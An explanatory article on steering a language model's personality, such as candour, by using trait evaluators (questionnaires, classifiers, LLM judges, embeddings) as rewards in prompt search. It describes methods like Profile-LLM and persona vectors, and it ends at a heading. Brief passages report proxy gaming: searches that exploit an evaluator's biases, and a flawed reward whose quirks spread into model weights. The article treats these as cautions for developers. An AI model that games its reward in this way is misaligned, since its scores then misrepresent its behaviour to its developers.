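# Using trait evaluators as rewards to steer a language model towards a named personality

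## What is a trait evaluator, and how does it become a reward?

A trait evaluator is a model, classifier or test that scores how strongly a language model's output shows a named trait, such as candour or extraversion. Researchers use these scores to describe and compare the personalities that chatbots display, and can also use them to steer a personality. A search procedure rewrites the model's instructions, keeps the versions that score higher, and repeats. The score then works as a reward in the machine-learning sense, a number that an optimisation procedure tries to increase.

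Take a developer who wants a candid assistant. This is an ordinary product feature: OpenAI offers "Candid" as one of ChatGPT's preset personalities and promises honest feedback with clear next steps. Developers who build their own assistants can set the personality in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's messages, and OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends that they do. Suppose this developer has written three drafts:

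- Draft A: "Be candid."
- Draft B: "Give honest feedback. Name the biggest risk in any plan, then suggest a next step."
- Draft C: "You are a blunt adviser who never sugarcoats anything."

The developer sends the same twenty user questions to the assistant under each draft and has a second model rate every reply for candour from 1 to 5. Suppose the averages are 3.1, 3.9 and 4.4. The developer could ship draft C. Alternatively, the developer could give all three drafts and their averages to a third model, ask it for a better draft, score that one too, and let these steps repeat overnight.

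The overnight version has three roles. The target model is the one the developer wants to steer. The trait evaluator scores its replies. The optimiser uses past scores to propose new prompts. A single model can fill two of these roles. *Profile-LLM* (Dai, Shie and colleagues, 2025), for example, used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model, as both target and optimiser. A person can also be the optimiser, since writing prompts by hand already means changing the text, measuring the result and keeping the better version, as Wolfe points out in *Automatic Prompt Optimization*.

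The evaluator can be simple. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), it is a paragraph of instructions for a language model, which judges how strongly a reply reflects a given trait, explains its judgment in under 25 words, and then gives a rating from 1 to 5. Questionnaires and trained classifiers can also serve as evaluators.

### What counts as a trait

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a psychology textbook chapter, lists three criteria. People with the trait behave somewhat consistently across situations, so someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. Their behavior stays somewhat stable over the years. People also differ in how much of the trait they have, which rules out behavior like walking on two feet that nearly everyone shares.

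It is an open question whether a language model can have a personality in the human sense. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) set this question aside and use "personality" to mean the systematic differences that users perceive between models. This definition is enough for steering, because the developer only needs a pattern of behaviour that varies with the prompt.

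A single candid reply is weak evidence of such a pattern. Psychologists call the momentary expression of a trait a state, and a person's states vary a great deal. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for personality states. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between people, so roughly 67 to 82 per cent of the variation came from the same person behaving differently at different moments. These figures shouldn't be applied to language models, but the reason for averaging over many questions is the same. An assistant may be candid about a business plan and flatter the same user's poetry.

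In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel questioned whether people have general traits. He observed that children who cheat on school tests may follow every rule in a game and never lie to their parents, so perhaps no general trait of honesty connects these behaviours. His objection started a long dispute about how much behaviour depends on the person and how much on the situation. Similarly, a candour score describes the assistant only over the kinds of question used to calculate it.

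A reply can also have a candid tone without candid content, for example if it opens with "I'll be blunt" and then praises a hopeless plan. OpenAI's description of the Candid preset includes both, since "less small talk" concerns tone, while calling out risks and gaps concerns content. Elsewhere on the same help page, OpenAI defines a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's responses, and adds that the choice doesn't change its capabilities or safety rules. A developer may want only the tone, but needs to decide this before scoring, because an evaluator given only the word "candid" may reward either.

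Most work on personality in language models avoids home-made traits and uses the Big Five, also known as the Five-Factor Model. It grew out of the idea that ordinary language already has words for every important difference between people. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 such words from a dictionary in the 1930s, and later researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together descriptions that tend to go together, to reduce the mass to five dimensions. Noba describes them roughly as follows:

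- Openness: a tendency to appreciate new art, ideas, values and feelings.
- Conscientiousness: a tendency to be careful, punctual and hardworking, and to follow rules.
- Extraversion: a tendency to be talkative and sociable, often with a dominant style.
- Agreeableness: a tendency to go along with others rather than assert one's own opinions.
- Neuroticism: a tendency to feel anger, worry and sadness often, and to be sensitive in dealings with others.

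Each trait is a continuous scale on which most people fall near the middle, and a person's position on one scale is only weakly related to their position on the others.

Candour isn't on the list, and it doesn't fit neatly under Agreeableness. One common breakdown of that trait includes straightforwardness, but agreeable people also tend to go along with what others think, which users don't want from a candid adviser. A developer who used an off-the-shelf Agreeableness test to measure candour would reward some candid behaviour and some of its opposite.

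### The objective

Dai and colleagues write the aim of the search as a formula:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in X}\big[\, s(x, M_{\text{target}}(Q \oplus x)) \,\big]$$

Here $Q$ is a candidate prompt and $x$ is one test input, such as a user's question. $Q \oplus x$ is the prompt joined to the input, and $M_{\text{target}}(Q \oplus x)$ is the target model's reply. The evaluator $s$ turns the input and the reply into a numerical score. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average score over the set of test inputs $X$, and "arg max" selects the prompt with the highest average.

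The same formula applies to tasks other than personality. *APEX* (2026), a paper on optimising prompts for tasks in general, uses it with an evaluation function that may simply check for a match with the correct answer. It treats the model and the evaluation function as black boxes, so the optimiser has access only to their inputs and outputs. It has no gradient, the mathematical signal that shows which small change would raise the score. According to Wolfe, gradients are hard to use here because many models are available only through an interface that returns text, and because a prompt consists of separate words, which cannot change by a small amount. The optimiser therefore proposes whole texts and uses their scores to guide later proposals. In *IROTE* (2025), for example, an optimiser model is given earlier descriptions of a trait with their marks out of 10 and writes a new one.

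We can score a prompt for arithmetic against known answers, but there are none for candour, so $s$ is always someone's guess at how to recognise candour in practice.

The formula also has two properties that a developer might not want. First, it averages the scores, which ignores their spread. A prompt whose replies score 5 on half the questions and 3 on the rest ties with a prompt that scores 4 throughout, although only the second is consistent in the way a trait requires. Dai and colleagues partly address this by giving credit for a question only when the target model picks a trait-typical answer to both the original wording and a paraphrase. Second, "arg max" selects the prompt that produces the most of the trait, but most people are moderately extraverted, and most users probably want a moderately candid assistant. For some traits, Dai and colleagues found that they could get an intermediate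 strength by stopping the search early.

### What selection does to the score

While the developer only reads the score, its flaws do limited harm. Suppose that the average score of a prompt has three parts:

$$\bar{s}(Q) = t(Q) + b(Q) + \varepsilon$$

The first term, $t(Q)$, is the candour that the replies show. The second, $b(Q)$, is the evaluator's systematic error on that kind of reply, such as giving higher scores to replies that contain the phrase "to be honest". The third, $\varepsilon$, is random error from the sampling of questions and replies. For one prompt fixed in advance, the random error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and the developer can investigate the systematic error and allow for it.

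Choosing the highest score changes this, because any of the three parts can put a prompt first. If all the prompts are equally candid, the evaluator has no systematic error, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest-scoring of three prompts will score about 0.17 points above its true level on average. The highest-scoring of 200 will score about 0.55 points above it, entirely through luck. A count of 200 is realistic because Dai and colleagues generated that many prompts per trait in their longer runs.

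Scoring the winning prompt again on questions that the search never used, which is one form of held-out test, removes the part of its score that came from luck. It doesn't remove the evaluator's systematic error. If the evaluator overrates the phrase "to be honest", a search through hundreds of prompts has a good chance of finding one that makes the target model use the phrase constantly, and the evaluator will give the same undeserved points on the new questions. An optimiser that uses past scores is more likely to find such a prompt than blind sampling is, because it writes new prompts that resemble earlier winners.

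A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one actually wanted. The candour score was always a proxy, but it becomes a target only when it is used to decide which prompts to keep. A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

Reliability is how consistent a score stays when someone repeats the measurement or changes the evaluator. Dai and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the same personality questionnaire 15 times, with the questions in a different random order each time. Changing the order alone gave its scores an average standard deviation of 0.44 on a five-point scale, so the researchers reported averages over all 15 runs. Changing the evaluator can reveal errors specific to one evaluator. *PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality by altering a model's internal activations, reports that several evaluator models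 all scored the trait "self-interested" between 4.5 and 8 out of 100, however strongly the system steered towards it. Their agreement makes such an error an unlikely explanation for the low scores, but the evaluators could all share a bias.

Validity is how far a score reflects the trait it is named after. Even a perfectly reliable score can lack validity. For example, a model may tick "I am talkative" on a questionnaire and then answer every user in one curt line, in which case the questionnaire hasn't measured talkativeness in conversation. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found only a weak correlation between what assistants report about their own personality and how people perceive it.

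Gaming is a rise in the score, within one optimisation run, without a matching rise in the trait. The term does not imply that any model intends it. Dai and colleagues saw that their own set-up could be gamed because the score came from multiple-choice questions. An optimiser given this information could write a prompt such as "always pick the most sociable option", which would raise the Extraversion score without changing how the model behaves in conversation. They therefore rewrote the example questions as open-ended ones before showing them to the optimiser.

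### Refining a prompt and training the weights

Nothing described so far changes the target model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Prompt refinement repeatedly rewrites a prompt, guided by scores, so the model returns to its old behaviour when the prompt is removed.

The same evaluator can instead guide changes to the weights. In reinforcement learning, the target model writes replies, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In preference optimisation, the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour the better reply in each pair. A trait evaluator can decide which reply is better, but there are other ways to get the pairs. For example, Maiya and colleagues took the preferred replies from a teacher model instructed to play a given character, and the rejected ones from the model in training, which had no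 such instructions.

Frising and Balcells describe the choice between training and prompting as a trade-off between resources and robustness. Training needs data, computing power and access to the weights, but it shapes behaviour reliably across many inputs. Prompts need fewer resources and are flexible, but they break easily. Maiya and colleagues tested the robustness claim on 11 personas and three models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They added instructions telling the model to drop any role-play, then used a classifier to check whether the persona survived. Personas set by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant. Fine-tuned personas held up best on average.

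This robustness is a drawback when the reward is flawed, because the flaw goes into the weights along with the trait and no longer depends on any particular prompt. This is why much of the clearest evidence on drift comes from weight training. Drift is a change over time in what the rewarded trait amounts to in practice, or in where it appears. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts a case in which a reward for a "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins, and mentions of goblins then spread to replies that the model wrote without the Nerdy prompt.

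## How does an evaluator turn a reply into a trait score?

An evaluator turns some part of the target model's output into a number, and evaluators differ in which part they use. A multiple-choice test records only the answer the model picks, while a second language model acting as a judge can read a whole reply. This matters for steering because a search for higher scores puts no pressure on anything the evaluator leaves out.

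### Questionnaires and scenario tests

Many researchers give language models personality tests that psychologists wrote for people. The Big Five Inventory (BFI), for example, consists of 44 statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the respondent rates each one from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). A scoring key then combines the ratings. Eight of the statements concern extraversion, but three of these describe its opposite, so the key subtracts their ratings from 6:

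$$E = \frac{x_1 + x_{11} + x_{16} + x_{26} + x_{36} + (6 - x_6) + (6 - x_{21}) + (6 - x_{31})}{8}$$

Here $x_i$ is the rating for statement $i$. For instance, statement 1 is "talkative" and statement 6 is "reserved". The reversed statements limit the effect of a habit of agreeing, so a model that answers 5 to everything scores 3.5 on extraversion.

Language models often refuse such questions. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave the BFI to eight models, which on average refused 53.9 per cent of the questions when they could answer freely and 30.8 per cent when they had to choose an option. The researchers suspect that the introspective wording causes the refusals. They built an alternative called TRAIT, which has 8,000 questions about everyday situations. The models refused only about 3 per cent of these when they could answer freely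 and none in multiple choice.

To make TRAIT, Lee and colleagues started with 71 statements from the BFI and from a short questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and matched each description with five situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge. Every situation then became a question with four possible answers. One example went through these stages:

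- Original statement: "I'm outgoing and sociable."
- More specific description: the person prefers sociable hobbies to solitary ones.
- Situation: a user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do.
- Answers typical of high extraversion: keep the walks social, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class.
- Answers typical of low extraversion: start walking alone, or take up a quiet, solitary hobby.

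The answer key counts either high answer as 1 and either low answer as 0, so the average is the share of high answers. The researchers determine which answer a model favours by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the four options, averaged over two arrangements. They asked two psychology professionals to guess whether options were high or low in a sample of 200 items, and the guesses matched the key 97.5 per cent of the time.

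Each description had to be tested in more than one situation because the models' answers depended heavily on the setting. For more than half of the extraversion descriptions, the models gave high answers in two or three of the five situations.

A score can work as a reward only if it responds to changes in the prompt, and TRAIT scores do. When Lee and colleagues instructed four models to be high or low in a trait, the models scored 85.2 out of 100 on average in the requested direction. High neuroticism was harder to bring out, averaging 72.3.

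A scenario test ignores how a model writes, so it misses a warm tone, a long reply or a point that the model raises without being asked. The walking example also asks about the user's life, which makes the answer a poor guide to the model's own personality. A good adviser would probably recommend walking alone because the user wants peace, but the answer key would count this as a sign of low extraversion. Lee and colleagues found that models trained to be assistants averaged 32.8 on extraversion, against 46.9 for models without this training. Some of that gap may reflect better advice rather than a more reserved personality.

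### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that already carry labels, such as "high extraversion" and "low extraversion", and then labels new ones. A typical classifier with two labels calculates a number $z$ from the features of a text and converts it into a probability:

$$p(\text{high} \mid \text{text}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probability is one half when $z$ is 0 and approaches 1 as $z$ grows. An optimiser can use it as a reward, but it measures the classifier's confidence in the label rather than the strength of the trait. A mildly candid reply may score 0.99 because it is clearly on the candid side, which leaves a much more candid reply almost no room to score higher.

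Lee and colleagues trained a classifier called T-EVALUATOR on their own questions. It receives a situation, a question and one answer, and returns a label instead of a probability. The label is either the trait or its level, high or low. On a separate questionnaire of 300 statements, T-EVALUATOR identified the right trait 63.7 per cent of the time and the right level 92.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4, given no examples, scored 49.7 per cent for the trait and 97.7 per cent for the level.

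So training helped the classifier name the trait but not judge its level, which is what a trait reward needs. The comparison also used short questionnaire statements, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle full chatbot replies. To score candour, a developer would first have to collect and label hundreds or thousands of examples, and the classifier would learn the labellers' idea of candour.

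### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to act as an evaluator. It needs no labelled examples. The developer describes the trait in words, and the judge reads the question and the reply. The judge prompt in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* has slots for the trait's name, a list of factors to consider, the question and the reply.

The score depends mostly on the list of factors in the judge's prompt. For extraversion, these are sociability, assertiveness, enthusiasm, positive affect (cheerful feeling), talkativeness and energy in social settings. They are more concrete than the word "extraversion", but the prompt doesn't rank them, and it allows the judge to consider other factors. A cheerful reply to a question about tax could gain points for enthusiasm and positive affect without being sociable. The list also doesn't include any features that should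 lower the score.

The prompt defines only the ends of the scale, with 1 for a very low reflection of the trait and 5 for a very high one. It leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 to the judge. The judge gives a short explanation before the rating because a language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, so the explanation can inform the rating only if it comes first.

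The same appendix shows how easily a judge can score something other than its label. It prints a second prompt labelled "fluency", but the instruction is to rate how strongly the reply shows the personality trait. This is probably a copying error, since one set of replies from Llama 3 8B scored 1.0 for neuroticism and 5.0 for fluency, which would be odd if both scores measured neuroticism. Readers still can't tell from the printed prompt what the fluency judge received.

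Other judge prompts define every point on the scale. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, asked models to answer each of the 44 BFI statements with a short sentence in their own words. GPT-4 then rated how strongly each sentence agreed with the statement. GPT-4's instructions for talkativeness give "I am definitely talkative" as an example of a 5, "It depends" as a 3 and "I am very quiet" as a 1. The usual BFI key turns the 44 ratings into five trait scores.

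The method used by Hoppe and colleagues is still a questionnaire, with a more flexible answer format. The separate judge's only input is what the model wrote about itself, in sentences of fewer than 15 words, so they go too far in arguing that the judge gives an external measure of how the model actually behaves.

### The persona vectors pipeline

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, introduced a fuller procedure for going from a trait description to a score. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, reuse it and print the prompts. Both papers steer models by changing their internal activations, but the scoring method works equally well for prompts. For sycophancy, the steps are as follows:

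1. A description defines the trait. A sycophantic model emphasises praise and agreement, and adapts its views to the user's even at the cost of accuracy.
2. Five pairs of system prompts turn the description into instructions. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, for example by telling the model to please the user, and the other asks for the opposite.
3. Twenty questions give the trait a chance to appear. The target model answers each of them under all ten system prompts, which produces 200 replies. These questions differ from the 20 that the researchers used to find the steering direction.
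4. A judge prompt restates the description as things to look for in a reply. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, must answer with a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or with the word "REFUSAL" if the target model declined to answer.
5. A program calculates the score from the probabilities of the judge's possible answers.

The last step uses more information than the judge's single most likely number. The program takes the 20 most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) that the judge could produce, keeps those that are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and calculates a weighted average. In its usual form, this is

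$$s = \frac{\sum_k k \, p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the number $k$. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to 80, 0.3 to 70 and 0.2 to 90. The score is then 79. This helps an optimiser, because two prompts that would both get a plain 80 can now receive slightly different scores. The price is that the judge must answer with the number alone, so the developer gets no explanation to check.

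The pipeline needs a second judge prompt, which scores coherence from 0 to 100, because a nonsensical reply can still get a high trait score. In one example, Izawa and colleagues steered a model towards humour and asked it how to recycle household items. With moderately strong steering, the reply became a series of disconnected jokes about paper and plastic bottles. It still scored 86.9 for humour, almost the same as the 87.9 for a readable reply without steering, while coherence fell from 78.3 to 10.7. The trait judge's instructions were to focus only on the trait, which gave it no basis for penalising nonsense.

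Izawa and colleagues also compared the judge with people. For each of six traits, three annotators saw ten pairs of replies and chose the reply in each pair that showed more of the trait. Their choices matched the judge's scores 92.8 per cent of the time, ranging from 86.7 per cent for "evil" to 100 per cent for "passionate". Guessing would give 50 per cent. However, every pair contained one reply scored above 80 and one scored between 10 and 30. The result supports the judge on large differences, but the comparison didn't cover gaps as small as 82 versus 85, and a prompt search soon involves choosing between averages that close.

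The instructions and the scoring also overlap somewhat. One system prompt for "passionate" includes an instruction to end with a call to action, and the judge prompt lists motivating calls to action as a sign of passion. A high score under that system prompt partly shows that the model can follow instructions.

### Comparisons with other texts

A judge can also compare two texts instead of giving each a number. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, gave judges pairs of journal posts, one from a steered model and one from the same model without steering. Each judge read a prompt describing the trait and chose whether post A or post B showed more of it. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o were the judges, and people did the same task.

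Courtis and Hu counted a result as correct only if the judges picked out the steered text more than 80 per cent of the time. For conscientiousness, 94 per cent of results from language-model judges and 98 per cent from human judges met this standard. For openness, only 50 and 30 per cent did. The researchers suggest that language models already show so much openness in their writing that an increase is hard to notice. The steering may instead have failed, and the comparisons alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

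A developer can turn comparisons into a reward by counting how often the replies under each new prompt beat a fixed set of reference replies. This avoids having to define what a 3 or a 4 means on a rating scale. But a win only shows that one reply has more of the trait than the other, so an evasive reply can still beat another evasive reply. Once a prompt's replies beat the references on every question, its score can't rise any further, so the developer needs stronger references.

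Embeddings offer a cheaper comparison. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. Courtis and Hu collected reference texts that show a high level of each trait and averaged their vectors. They then scored a new text by the cosine of the angle between its vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the average reference vector $\mathbf{r}$:

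$$s = \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}$$

A cosine score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers also scored ordinary text and random words, because a score of 0.8 means little unless you know what unrelated text would score.

They also used this score as a target, searching over 625 initial combinations of steering settings for the highest similarity, minus a penalty for worse results on a general knowledge test. But an embedding reflects what a text is about as well as how it is written. Courtis and Hu write, "Discussing openness is not the same as demonstrating it." In their results, text steered away from openness was closer to the openness references than text steered towards it. Similarly, an essay on the value of honest feedback might score well for candour without giving any feedback.

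### Writing a rubric for candour

A rubric is the set of written criteria a judge uses to score a reply. In people, candour means saying what one really thinks, but a judge cannot see what the target model thinks, if it thinks anything. The rubric therefore has to describe candour by what the judge can see in the question and the reply.

Observable signs of the trait come first in the evaluator's prompt, and counter-signs help to separate it from similar traits. The sycophancy prompt that Izawa and colleagues use, for example, contrasts flattery with balanced information that might contradict the user. The prompt also needs to describe the ends of the scale, because a low score can mean either that the trait is absent or that the reply shows its opposite. The persona vectors prompts use 0 for absence, whereas Hoppe and colleagues use 1 for the opposite and 3 for neutral. If the developer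 doesn't choose between these meanings, the judge has to decide whether a neutral reply should score as low as a dishonest one on an honesty scale.

Exclusions tell the judge what to ignore. For candour, the most important one is rudeness. The trait definitions that Hoppe and colleagues used to generate training data list "blunt" under low agreeableness, next to "critical" and "competitive", and a judge may well treat a harsh tone as evidence of candour. A short rubric could read:

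- **Trait:** The reply tells the user plainly about problems that matter to their decision, including unwelcome ones.
- **Signs:** It names the most serious problem, explains why it is a problem, and gives a clear opinion.
- **Counter-signs:** It leaves out or plays down a serious problem, or offers praise that nothing in the user's message supports.
- **Score 1:** It hides or denies a serious problem.
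- **Score 3:** It mentions a serious problem but stays vague about it or its importance.
- **Score 5:** It states the most serious problem plainly, gives the reason, and explains what this means for the decision.
- **Ignore:** Tone, length, insults, and announcements such as "I'll be honest".
- **Not applicable:** The question gives no occasion for unwelcome information.

Suppose a user plans to resign and put £60,000 of savings into a café that sells only cold-brew coffee. Rent is £4,000 a month. The user expects 200 customers a day from the first week because no other café in town specialises in cold brew, and asks for an opinion. Here are three possible replies:

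- **Flattering:** "I'll be completely honest: this is a brilliant idea! You'll have the market to yourself, and people will love your passion. Go for it!"
- **Candid:** "I wouldn't resign yet. Nothing in your plan supports 200 customers a day, and the lack of competitors may mean that few people want cold brew. Rent alone would use up your savings in 15 months. Try a market stall first and count your sales."
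- **Merely rude:** "This is a stupid plan, and only a fool would put money into it. Keep your day job."

The scores below are invented. The first column shows scores from a judge told only to rate candour from 1 to 5, and the second shows scores from a judge given the rubric. The third shows how many of three criteria written for this particular plan each reply meets: questioning the customer figure, pointing out how fast the rent would use up the savings, and advising against resigning now.

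| Reply | Bare instruction (1–5) | Rubric (1–5) | Plan-specific criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Candid | 4 | 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Merely rude | 5 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

With the bare instruction, the rude reply scores highest, so a search would favour prompts that produce more replies like it. Under the rubric it scores 2, because it delivers an unwelcome verdict but never identifies a problem with the plan. If it also pointed out that nothing supports the customer figure, its score should rise, even with the insults left in. A developer who also wants courtesy should score courtesy separately, as the persona vectors pipeline does with coherence, so that politeness can't make up for missing candour.

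Criteria written for a single scenario leave the judge less to interpret. It only has to check whether the reply questions the customer figure, and it gives no credit for the phrase "I'll be completely honest". But someone has to write new criteria for every question, and these cover only the problems the writer noticed. If the writer overlooked a missing food licence, a reply that points it out would get no credit, even though a candid adviser should mention it.

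### Questions that give the trait no chance to appear

If a user asks how many grams there are in an ounce, the assistant can't show candour or the lack of it. A judge that must return a number will still return one, and this can mislead a search. Suppose that 8 of the developer's 20 test questions are of this kind. Under one prompt, the assistant gives excellent candid advice on the other 12, which score 5, and answers the factual questions plainly, which score 1 because the judge finds no candour in them. The average is

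$$\frac{12 \times 5 + 8 \times 1}{20} = 3.4$$

A second prompt produces equally good advice but also makes the assistant add uninvited criticism to its factual answers. If the judge gives those answers a 3, the average rises to 4.2, and the search keeps the second prompt even though it makes the assistant more annoying. If the average leaves out the eight factual questions, both prompts score 5.

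The persona vectors pipeline reduces this problem by using questions that suit the trait. A developer who wants a more natural mix can mark some questions as not applicable, but should decide this from the question alone, before generating any replies. Otherwise an assistant that dodges a difficult question might get "not applicable" instead of a 1, and dodging would raise its average. The developer should also record the number of refusals next to the average. If the average leaves refusals out, a prompt that makes the assistant refuse 18 questions and answer two candidly gets a perfect score.

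## How do the scores steer the rewriting of a prompt?

Prompt refinement uses the trait scores both to select which prompts to keep and to inform what the optimiser writes next. Some systems give the optimiser only the scores, and others add written criticism of the replies.

### One round for the candour prompt

Suppose the developer with the three candour drafts now has a judge that uses the rubric. One round of the search could go as follows, with invented scores:

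1. The judge scores the replies under the existing drafts. "Be candid" averages 2.8 and draft B averages 3.7. The blunt adviser of draft C averages only 3.0, because the rubric gives no credit for a harsh tone.
2. The optimiser receives the three drafts with their averages and a description of the task, and writes four new prompts.
3. The target model answers the same twenty questions under each new prompt, which produces 80 replies.
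4. The judge scores every reply, and a program averages the scores for each prompt.
5. The program adds the new prompts to its record and puts the best three of all seven into the next request to the optimiser.

| New prompt | Average |
|---|---|
| D: "Find the most serious problem in the user's plan, state it in the first sentence, and explain why it matters." | 4.2 |
| E: "You are a merciless critic who never praises anything." | 2.7 |
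| F: "Give honest feedback. Name the biggest risk in any plan, explain what it means for the user's decision, then suggest a next step." | 4.4 |
| G: "Be honest, warm and balanced." | 2.9 |

The next request contains prompts F, D and B. F is B with an added clause about what the risk means for the user's decision, and it scores 0.7 points higher. An optimiser that compares the two can build on that clause.

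Giving the optimiser only the top three prompts can also mislead it. B has 15 words, D has 20 and F has 23, so the optimiser might infer that longer prompts score higher. A long prompt that failed would be evidence against this, but it wouldn't be in the top three, so the optimiser wouldn't receive it.

### OPRO and Profile-LLM

Yang and colleagues introduced this kind of loop in 2024 under the name OPRO. The optimiser works from a meta-prompt, which contains past prompts, their scores and a request for a better prompt. Dai and colleagues built on OPRO for Profile-LLM, which their abstract calls PersonaPulse. They wanted an optimiser that could edit a structured description without breaking it, and a complete record of good prompts to return to later.

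Each prompt in Profile-LLM is a character profile with entries for career, personality, values, hobbies and behaviour. One profile for extraversion describes a "Joyful Ambassador" who organises spontaneous art nights. Under the meta-prompt, the optimiser must not name the trait, so the profile has to convey extraversion through what the character does and cares about.

At each step, the optimiser received the three best profiles so far, in ascending order of score, and wrote eight new ones. The search ran for 25 steps, or 200 profiles per trait, for openness, extraversion and neuroticism. It ran for 15 steps, or 120 profiles per trait, for agreeableness and conscientiousness, where the scores stopped rising early. The optimiser used a high sampling temperature of 1.2, which made its proposals more varied. The target model always gave its most likely answer.

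The paper is unclear about how many questions it uses to score new profiles. It says three per step, but then a profile could score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and many of the eight would tie. The three questions may instead be the examples in the meta-prompt, with the scores coming from all 200 training questions. This fits the paper's formula better, since it takes scores from the training set. Either way, three questions are too few for a developer copying the method to rely on.

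The score comes from TRAIT, the multiple-choice test of everyday situations, and gives credit only for answers that survive a rewording:

$$S = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|D|}$$

$D$ is the set of questions. $A$ contains the questions where the target model picks a trait-typical answer to the original wording, and $B$ contains those where it does so for a paraphrase. If the model picks trait-typical answers to 80 of 100 questions, and does so again for the paraphrases of 68 of those 80, the profile scores 0.68. Two of the four options are typical of the trait, so a model choosing at random would score about 0.25.

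So Profile-LLM scores profiles with an answer key, and no model reads the target model's prose during the search. The researchers hid the test format from the optimiser by joining each example situation to one of its answer options, picked at random. But the program still keeps whichever profiles make the target model choose the right options.

Dai and colleagues compared the finished profiles with two kinds of fixed prompt on 800 questions per trait, none of which the search had used. The description prompt tells the model that it is an assistant with the trait and lists matching statements from the Big Five Inventory, such as "Being talkative". The portrait prompt is a one-paragraph description of a person with the trait, written by GPT-3.5 for an earlier study.

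| Trait | No prompt | Description | Portrait | Profile-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.386 | 0.706 | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.615 | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.921 |
| Extraversion | 0.289 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.719 |
| Agreeableness | 0.512 | 0.783 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| Neuroticism | 0.163 | 0.434 | 0.248 | 0.870 |

The optimised profiles come first on every trait, but their leads of 0.002 on conscientiousness and 0.003 on agreeableness are each only about two questions out of 800. Their lead over the description prompts averages 0.12 across the five traits, and neuroticism accounts for 70 per cent of that. So the search made a large difference only where simple prompts had failed.

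The profiles had a smaller advantage on a second test, MPI. This questionnaire has 120 statements rated from 1 to 5 and was not used in the search. The profiles scored highest on openness and neuroticism and second on the other three traits. Their overall average was 4.57, against 4.46 for the portraits and 4.35 for the descriptions.

Under the portrait prompt, the model's neuroticism score depended heavily on the test. It scored 4.32 out of 5 on MPI, where it described itself as anxious, but only 0.248 on TRAIT, where it rarely chose the anxious option in a concrete situation. The optimised profile scored high on both tests, with 4.55 on MPI and 0.870 on TRAIT.

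It is less clear why the neuroticism profile worked. GPT-4o summarised one profile from each of steps 6, 16 and 24. The summaries read like short stories about a compassionate mediator, a composed crisis negotiator, and a rescuer who overcomes self-doubt. Dai and colleagues interpret the sequence as a rise in anxiety, because the stakes grow from a quarrel to a threat to life. But staying composed in a crisis is close to the opposite of neuroticism, so the summaries don't explain why the target model chose neurotic answers.

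### Other models

Optimising a prompt takes many model calls, so reusing the result would help. Dai and colleagues tried the profiles from Llama 3.1 8B on seven other models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and also ran a new search for each model.

The smallest models gained little or nothing. Llama 3.2 1B scored between 0.24 and 0.34 without any prompt, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the profiles barely changed its scores. Gemma 3 1B started higher, but every kind of prompt lowered its scores. Even the instruction to choose the option that shows the trait cut its openness score from 0.610 to 0.420. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't understand personality, and they rule out a failure to follow instructions. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that was merely confused by the extra text would also drift towards 0.25.

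Models in the middle gained the most. On Gemma 3 4B, a new search beat the borrowed profile on all five traits, for instance by 0.746 to 0.635 on extraversion. But on Mistral 7B, a new search reached only 0.233 for neuroticism, while the profile borrowed from Llama reached 0.484.

On the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the search brought no overall benefit. Averaged over the five traits, the description prompt scored 0.902, the borrowed profile 0.901, and the profile optimised for that model 0.896. For neuroticism, a single sentence telling the model it was an assistant with the trait scored 0.939.

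Commercial assistants in 2026 run on far more capable models than these, so for a Big Five trait, a developer should try a plain description before running a search. This advice is less certain for candour, which has no standard list of descriptive statements and which this experiment did not measure.

### Stopping at a moderate strength

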